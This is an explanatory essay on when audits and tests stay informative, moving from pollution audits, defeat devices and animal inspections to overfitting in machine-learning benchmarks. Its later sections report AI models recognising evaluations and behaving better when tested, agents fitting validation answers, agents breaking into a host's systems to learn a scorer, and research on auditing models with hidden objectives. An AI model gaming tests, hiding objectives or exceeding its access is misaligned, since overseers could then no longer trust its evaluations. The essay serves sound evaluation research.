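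Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, mostly from lower pollution. These figures depend on uncertain estimates of pollution's harm and an incomplete estimate of what it cost factories to reduce it.

### When the audit has to differ from the test

The rechecks in Gujarat used the same methods as the original audits. That was enough to catch invented readings, because a factory's true emissions did not depend on who measured them. Repeating a measurement is less useful when the agent behaves differently during the test.

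Car makers in Europe had this opportunity for years, because they certified their cars in a laboratory on a fixed driving cycle that they knew in advance. They could prepare cars to do well on that cycle, and the gap between fuel use in the laboratory and on the road widened. Volkswagen went further and installed software in its diesel cars that recognized official test conditions and ran the pollution controls properly only then. Regulators could not have discovered this by repeating the laboratory test, so d in the deterrence condition was zero however high p was.

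Researchers in the United States found the excess pollution by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted using the software, known as a defeat device. The European Union has since adopted a more realistic laboratory cycle and added a road test for pollutants such as nitrogen oxides. New cars there also record their fuel use, so regulators can compare everyday consumption with official figures. A car maker can still prepare for a road test, but the car has to perform well over a much wider range of conditions.

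In education, researchers can similarly check whether higher scores reflect learning by comparing them with scores on a test that schools have no reason to prepare for. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein et al., 2000) compared the Texas gains mentioned earlier with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of American pupils and has no consequences for their schools. Gains on the state test were much larger than those on the national one. Daniel Koretz, an education researcher who has made many such comparisons, uses the term "score inflation" for the part of a gain that does not reflect learning.

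Comparing gains on the two tests can overstate the effect of drilling. Suppose scores rise by 12 points on a state test and by 4 on the national one, measured on the same scale. Up to 8 points of the gain could come from drilling. But if the state test covers topics that the national test leaves out, some of those 8 points could reflect real learning of those topics. Pupils may also try less hard on the national test because it doesn't count. That would lower their national scores every year, so it would distort the gain only if their effort changed.

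The national assessment doesn't report a score for each school, so schools have nothing to gain from preparing for it and its results can stay informative. For the same reason, it doesn't deter any particular school from drilling, since a school that raises its state scores this way faces no penalty. The state can use the national results to judge how far to trust its own test, but it has to decide how to respond.

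### Inspections in nature

Some plants and animals also check more directly whether a partner or rival is what it seems. Soybeans and other legumes house bacteria in small root growths called nodules. The plant feeds the bacteria, which convert nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. Bacteria that took the food without providing nitrogen would have more energy to reproduce.

In *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism* (2003), Kiers and colleagues forced normally cooperative bacteria to cheat by surrounding soybean nodules with a gas mixture that contained no nitrogen. These bacteria reproduced less than those in ordinary air, apparently because the plant supplied their nodules with less oxygen. Since both groups were the same kind of bacteria, the plant must have been responding to the supply of nitrogen, which is the goal itself, rather than to some other sign of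 a bad strain. It can also respond to each nodule separately, so it doesn't have to punish cooperative bacteria elsewhere on the root.

Paper wasps check a signal against another cue. Females have black facial markings that indicate how strong they are. These markings don't seem to take much energy to produce, so energy use alone probably doesn't stop weak wasps from evolving the markings of strong ones. Tibbetts and Dale (2004), in *A socially enforced signal of quality in a paper wasp*, altered the markings of some wasps and staged contests between strangers. Losers with altered markings received more aggression from the winners than other losers did. A contest reveals a wasp's strength better than her face does, so a wasp whose markings exaggerate her strength risks extra attacks. In the deterrence condition, these attacks are the penalty F. They can help keep the markings informative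 even though most wasps that see them never start a fight.

An inspection can also come too late. In nursery web spiders, a male offers the female food wrapped in silk, and she feeds on it while they mate. Opening the gift lets her check directly for the food she wants. McCoy and Haig cite research in which males offered worthless gifts in 58 percent of field trials. The males wrapped these gifts in more silk, which hid the contents and kept the female busy long enough to mate. By the time she discovers the trick, the male has already mated with her, and she can't undo it.

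Male fiddler crabs use their large claw both to display and to fight. McCoy and Haig report that when a male loses this claw, he grows a large but fragile replacement 44 percent of the time. A fight would serve as an audit, revealing the weakness that a display hides. But if the claw's size usually deters rivals, few of them will test it, and a bluffing male will be exposed only occasionally.

### How agents respond to audits

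An audit that works well at first may work less well once agents adapt. One danger is capture, in which the auditor starts to serve the audited. Auditors who return to the same place every year get to know the people there, which makes it easier to arrange a bribe. Olken's experiment involved only a brief series of visits, and he suggests that a longer program might need to rotate its auditors regularly. Fewer audits with higher penalties might also help, because officials and auditors would have fewer chances to meet.

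Rotating auditors does not help if they all have the same incentive. Gujarat already limited how long a firm could audit the same factory, but the next auditor was just as dependent on being hired. Rechecking the auditors' work addresses that problem, but Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the recheckers might begin to collude with the auditors if the system lasted longer than two years. A third layer of checks could be small. If 20 percent of the original readings were rechecked, repeating 20 percent of those rechecks would cover 4 percent of the original readings. The third layer would help only if its staff were independent of both the auditors and the recheckers.

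Agents may also prepare for an audit. In Gujarat, factories under both systems arranged their audit dates in advance, so they could run their pollution controls that day and switch them off afterwards. The unannounced rechecks made this riskier. American polluters seem to have done much the same on days when official monitors were running.

Some agents avoid the audit altogether. Around 30 percent of the factories in the Gujarat study submitted no report in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old system, these included especially dirty factories. A factory that would face a severe penalty for an honest report may prefer to risk the penalty for sending none. The penalty for a missing report therefore needs to be at least as severe as the one for bad results.

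People can also shift their gaming to whatever auditors ignore. In Java, the auditors examined records and roads but not who had been hired. In villages that expected an audit, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on it than in other villages, and relatives of village officials were 8 points more likely. Overall, 30 percent of households had someone working on the project. Officials may have turned to hiring relatives because stealing materials had become riskier. Olken finds the evidence more consistent with favouritism than with officials wanting workers they could trust. If so, the fall in missing spending overstates how much corruption the audits prevented.

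Finally, audit results can become a proxy that agents try to raise. Village officials who know that auditors look for receipts can produce better receipts without building a better road. Olken checked for this, and his estimates suggest the villages spent more on their roads and did not just improve their paperwork, although this part of the evidence is not statistically significant. If the audits continued for years, officials would have more time to learn which documents satisfy the auditors. Outside evaluations of AI systems face similar pressure when developers train for them.

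Auditors could have gamed the accuracy bonus in Gujarat in the same way. The published formula averages the differences between an auditor's readings and the rechecks, counting overstatements as positive and understatements as negative. An auditor who overstated one water pollutant by half a standard deviation and understated another by the same amount could have received a perfect score. The bonus also depended on rank, so half the auditors would have received the top rate even if they had all agreed to understate pollution. Duflo and colleagues don't report that auditors did either. Counting every error as positive would remove the first loophole, and paying for accuracy against a fixed standard would remove the second.

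## How long does an evaluator kept out of training stay informative?

A held-out evaluator is a test or judge whose scores are not used in training. Training reinforces tricks that fool the reward model, but not tricks that would fool only the held-out evaluator.

Keeping an evaluator out of training gives incomplete protection, even when developers ignore its scores. If the evaluator has the same flaw as the reward model, a policy that learns to exploit that flaw will score well on both. This is partly why OpenAI's user trials failed to stop the flattering version of GPT-4o.

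Developers also usually act on the scores. Someone who trains ten models and releases the one with the highest test score has selected on the test, even though no model learned from it. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Otherwise the chosen model's error will look smaller than it is, sometimes much smaller.

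### The luckiest of many models

Suppose a developer tests k equally good models, and each score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. The model with the most favorable noise then gets the highest score, which overstates its quality on average by about 1.5s when k is 10 and 2.5s when k is 100.

On a test with 500 questions, of which each model can answer 80 percent, s is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The winner's score is then too high by:

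| Models compared | In units of s | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.8 |

The problem is smaller in practice, partly because models that take the same test share some of their luck. An unusually easy set of questions helps them all, and this shared luck doesn't affect which one wins. If the errors in their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the figures in the table halve.

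The models may also differ in true quality. If that quality has a standard deviation of 2s, the top scorer of ten will score about 3.4s above average, and about 2.8s of that lead will be real. The developer is right to choose that model, but should measure it again on fresh questions before publishing a score.

Someone who combines the results of many queries to a test can inflate a score much more than someone who only picks the best-scoring model. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, start from a known result about tests with two possible answers. In the worst case, k queries to a test of n examples allow someone to build a classifier whose score is too high by an amount proportional to √(k/n). With 100 queries and 10,000 examples, that is on the order of 10 percentage points, whereas picking the best of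 100 models that all guess at random would add only about 1.3 points.

Feldman and colleagues prove that the worst case is milder when there are many possible answers. Their limit shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of answers, at least while there are not too many queries.

### A holdout that reveals less

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the danger using data with nothing to learn. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and put half in a training set and half in a holdout set. Because the labels were random, no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50 percent.

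Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, then checked them on the holdout. An attribute passed if its correlation had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. About 500 of the 10,000 useless attributes pass by chance alone. The analyst combined 500 attributes into a single vote, and the resulting classifier scored over 63 percent on the holdout.

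The 63 percent comes from adding up many weak correlations. An attribute that passes has an average correlation of about 0.015 with the holdout labels, which is nearly useless alone. But 500 of them shift the vote by about 7.6 in the right direction, and the vote's standard deviation is about 22.4, so the vote is right 63 percent of the time. The analyst used the holdout only for checking, but those checks were enough to make it unreliable.

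Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the holdout. The analyst submits a query, such as a classifier's accuracy, and the algorithm calculates the answer on both the training set and the holdout. If the answers differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds a little random noise, it returns the training figure. The analyst could already calculate that figure, and so learns only that the holdout roughly agrees. If the answers differ by more, the algorithm returns the holdout figure with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget is used up.

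With a threshold of 4 points, for example, if a classifier scores 81 percent in training and 79 percent on the holdout, the gap is within the threshold and the method returns the training score of 81 percent. If a classifier scores 90 percent in training and 78 percent on the holdout, the 12-point gap exceeds the threshold, so the method returns a score near 78 percent and reduces the budget by one.

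The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a technique for protecting the people in a dataset. It limits how much any one record can change the answers, so the answers reveal little about the quirks of a particular holdout. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than about the square of that size. A holdout ten times as large can therefore withstand roughly a hundred times as many failures. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this limit on failed hypotheses as the method's main limitation.

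When the simulated analyst used Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was right to within the 4-point tolerance. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes did predict the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. Both experiments used looser settings than the proof requires, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover them.

Chatbot developers often have no training score to compare with a test score, since the test may resemble nothing in the training data. The proof also works with other estimates made in advance, so a developer could instead submit a predicted test score and learn only whether it was roughly right.

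An evaluator can reveal even less. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) studied AI agents that do machine learning research. In one experiment, the agent submitted a model and learned only whether it had beaten the best so far. Within fifty submissions, only about 14 million yes-or-no records can lead up to a seventh improvement. A test of 5,000 examples is large enough to limit the error for all of these records at once. With 95 percent confidence, the score is within 2.4 percentage points of its true value for the first model and within 4.7 for the seventh improvement.

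Across eight datasets, agents restricted to this one-bit feedback also did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

### Benchmarks that survived years of use

Researchers have reused some public tests for years without any such protection, and the results are better than the worst case would suggest. Researchers had used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images, to compare image classifiers for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

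Accuracy on the new tests was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 lower for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, later models lost the least. The best model fell from 98.4 to 95.5 percent, while the weakest, which used a much older method, fell from 85.6 to 73.1. If overfitting to the old tests explained the drop, later models should have lost the most, because they came from more rounds of tuning. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the order of the models hardly changed.

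Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They almost restored the original ImageNet scores by using only the easiest images they had collected. The old tests therefore still ranked models well, even though their scores overstated how well the models would do on slightly different images.

Roelofs et al. (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, reached a similar conclusion from 120 Kaggle competitions. Competitors could see their scores on a public test set during the competition, but a separate set, used only once, decided the final ranking. Comparing scores on the two sets showed little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls this deeply surprising because thousands of teams reuse the same data. At a smaller scale, *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*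 (2025) examined automated searches for the best training settings and found that over-tuning did no harm in about 60 percent of them and some harm in the rest.

One explanation is that successful strategies are simple. A model may perform well because of a few familiar choices, such as its size and training schedule, and a short description of those choices can't include details about individual test questions. Bertran and colleagues tested this by compressing an agent's strategy into a 32-token prompt. A new agent given only that prompt and the training data produced models that largely matched the performance of the original agent's models. In one case, the strategy for training a language model still worked when compressed to 16 tokens but failed at 8.

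They also produced the opposite result on purpose by giving agents access to the validation data, which was meant only for comparing models, and telling them to maximize the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the result on a separate holdout. These gains disappeared when a fresh agent tried to reproduce them from a short prompt. The good record of old benchmarks may therefore depend on researchers searching for better models in ordinary ways without seeing the answers.

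### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by votes from users, who each write a prompt and compare two anonymous answers. New prompts arrive every day, so developers can't simply memorize the questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could still test many unreleased versions there and publish only the best one's score. It counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

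Two identical copies of a model, submitted under different names to measure the effect of luck, scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical models' confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer exploits this noise by keeping the higher score. The intervals of about ±21 points imply a standard deviation of about 11. On average, the higher of two identical models' scores would then be about 6 points too high, and the highest of 27 would be about 22 points too high.

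The two sides also dispute how large the advantage is in practice. Singh and colleagues report a simulated advantage of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another, which can't both describe the same simulation. LMArena says Singh and colleagues chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

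Fresh votes do remove luck, and LMArena plans to use them. If a developer tests more than 10 models in parallel before a release, LMArena will mark the score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that the site's first responses had skipped the central issue, which is that developers can try dozens of models and leave the weaker scores unpublished.

But new votes can't remove an advantage that comes from matching voters' preferences. If users prefer a certain style, the version that wins the private tests may have more of that style, and later users will prefer it too. Private testing also gives developers data about those preferences. When Singh and colleagues ran three versions instead of one, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent.

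They then trained models with varying shares of Arena data in the training mixture. Raising the share from zero to 70 percent increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent but brought limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't measure performance on the Arena itself. The experiment still shows that training on a test's typical prompts can raise scores far more on similar tests than on other tasks.

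Singh and colleagues recommend that LMArena publish every score and limit each company to about three private versions at a time. LMArena says that any company may test as many versions as its system can handle, and that its testing policy has been public since March 2024.

### Contamination and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model has to fix a reported bug or add a feature, and its code must pass tests that it can't see. OpenAI introduced this version in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems and rejected the unsuitable ones. By February 2026, OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, which need different remedies.

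The first is faulty tests. OpenAI's auditors examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name not given in the problem. In 18.8 percent, they checked for features that weren't in the problem description. The 59.4 percent applies only to these difficult problems, and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem would score about 84 percent, only about three points above the best score at the time, 80.9 percent.

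The second reason is contamination, which means models have seen the problems or solutions in training. OpenAI had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some problems, all three could recall an original solution or the exact wording. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen.

In the score model, contamination is a form of gaming because it raises the scores of models that have seen the answers without improving their programming. Overly strict tests lower scores, possibly for every model. But the two faults make each other worse. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the problem didn't mention. The model's reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the software's release notes, so the problem tested its memory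 rather than its programming.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it showed fewer signs of contamination. Within eight months, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent. OpenAI then audited those tasks too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, reviewers working with AI agents judged 27.4 percent of them broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 34.1 percent broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent were actually broken and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026.

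If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model can earn at most 70 percent from the sound ones. The best model scored 80 percent, so at least 10 of its points came from broken tasks. Some of these have tests that check too little, so an incomplete solution passes. New questions of the same kind would not fix this fault, which engineers found in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, more than twice as often as the agent-assisted review did.

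### Why newer tests wear out sooner

The image benchmarks were still useful for ranking models after almost a decade. SWE-bench Verified lasted about 18 months, and OpenAI's endorsement of SWE-bench Pro lasted about five months.

Selection alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. The agents in Bertran and colleagues' study made many attempts quickly but overfitted little in ordinary use. A more important change is how developers collect training data. The image classifiers in Recht and colleagues' study learned from a defined training set, separate from the test. Large language models learn from huge collections of public text and code, which can include the test's questions and solutions even when developers keep the test itself out of training.

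Current models can also find unintended ways to pass. A coding model can write a partial solution that satisfies weak tests, and an agent with access to the validation data may fit its model to the answers if someone tells it to maximize the score. An image classifier can do little to exploit a wrong label in its test, which usually counts as an error.

Private questions can prevent contamination, and OpenAI now plans to invest more in tests that experts write privately. But outsiders can't easily check a private test for faults. Public access to SWE-bench's tests caused some of its problems, but it also let any interested group audit the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs its own evaluations, also labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark.

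### When the system recognises the test

A test can stay secret and still fail if the system recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. Volkswagen designed software to do this during emissions tests. An AI model might learn to do it in training without its developers intending it.

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, and OpenAI reported evidence of such recognition in September 2025. They measured evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model has recognised a situation as an evaluation, such as written reasoning that mentions being tested. It rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during an experimental training run. The researchers also found evidence that models acted covertly less often when they thought they were in a test.

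Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of cases when it recognises a test and in 10 percent when it does not. If it recognises 2 percent of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 9.8 percent. That rate falls to 8.1 percent if it recognises 20.6 percent of tests, and to 1.9 percent if it recognises 90 percent. The model would look much safer even though its behaviour in real use had not improved.

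More tests of the same kind would not remove this bias. Evaluators would need tests that models can't distinguish from ordinary use, or measurements of behaviour in ordinary use. Counting how often a model mentions being tested is only a partial check, because the model may recognise a test without saying so.

A system may also try to learn about an evaluator whose scores are kept out of training, because a system that has learned to seek high scores elsewhere may look for ways to get them in a new evaluation too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

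### Auditing models for hidden objectives

An auditor can investigate a model directly instead of relying on a fixed test, but it is hard to tell whether the investigation works because nobody normally knows what a model is hiding. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic solved this by training a model to have a hidden objective, which was to exploit known errors in reward models.

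Four teams then investigated it without knowing the objective. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, did not. With only four teams, differences in skill could also explain the result. Still, it shows that a hidden objective can escape auditors who see only a model's answers, even when auditors with fuller access can find it.

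*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used the same idea with 56 models and an automated auditor. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations, others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using a milder method for some and a stronger one for others.

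The auditor, a smaller Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. The auditor succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which had a second AI model write many varied texts for the audited model to continue, raised the success rate to 58 percent.

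Tools that examine a model's internal activity were less effective overall than the best tools based on prompts. One that was supposed to push models towards honesty reduced the auditor's success to 22.3 percent. A tool could reveal useful evidence and still not help, because the auditor used the tool too little or couldn't tell which evidence mattered. This is consistent with the result from Marks and colleagues, whose successful teams consisted of people and could examine the training data.

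The results depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs when the model had learned it from documents, even after the stronger training against confession. The tool helped much less when the behaviour came from example conversations, and the stronger training removed most of its benefit. Nobody knows which case a real hidden behaviour would resemble, so a single average success rate could be misleading. More generally, a monitor used as a training target can lose its value.

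The design also makes the auditor's task easier than a real one in some respects. An auditor outside the experiment would not know which of ten guesses was right. Every model in the benchmark has a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often the auditor would accuse a model that has none. Sheshadri and colleagues also refined their tools on 12 of the 56 models, which may have made the tools look slightly better than they would on new models, the same kind of leakage that affects other held-out tests.

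### Who controls the evaluator?

An evaluator's independence depends on who chooses and pays it, as well as on technical safeguards. In Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly when the factories they audited no longer chose and paid them. An AI developer that can choose its evaluator could look for a lenient one, or end the contract after an unwelcome report.

Most of the evidence about leaking benchmarks comes from people with a stake in the outcome. Many researchers on Singh's team work for Cohere, whose models compete on Chatbot Arena. LMArena was defending its own site, and OpenAI audited tests that it also used to report its own progress. The findings may still be right, but these interests give other groups a reason to replicate them. The test with two identical models is especially useful because anyone who can submit models to Chatbot Arena could repeat it.

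Outside evaluators usually need the developer's permission to see more than a model's answers. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could see unreleased models, training records and incidents that an outside test would miss. Their independence would depend on who pays them, who can dismiss them, and whether they can publish unfavourable findings without the company's approval.

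Closer access could also make an evaluator's tests less informative sooner. If embedded evaluators report a detailed score for every version of a model, developers can adjust the next version to suit the test. The evaluators could instead reveal only whether a version passed, as in Bertran and colleagues' experiment, and reserve some tests for the final decision. But developers need details to fix a dangerous fault, so evaluators could describe the fault fully and then check the repair with different cases.

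A pass is weaker evidence of safety if the developer can keep retraining and retesting until a version passes. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5 percent chance of passing a test by luck. If the developer retrains it ten times without fixing the problem, and each version's luck is independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent. If the first version to pass must also pass a second, unused test, the chance of a wrong approval falls to about 2 percent. This works only if a failure on the second test stops the release. If the developer can retrain and try both tests again, they gradually end up selecting models on the second test too.
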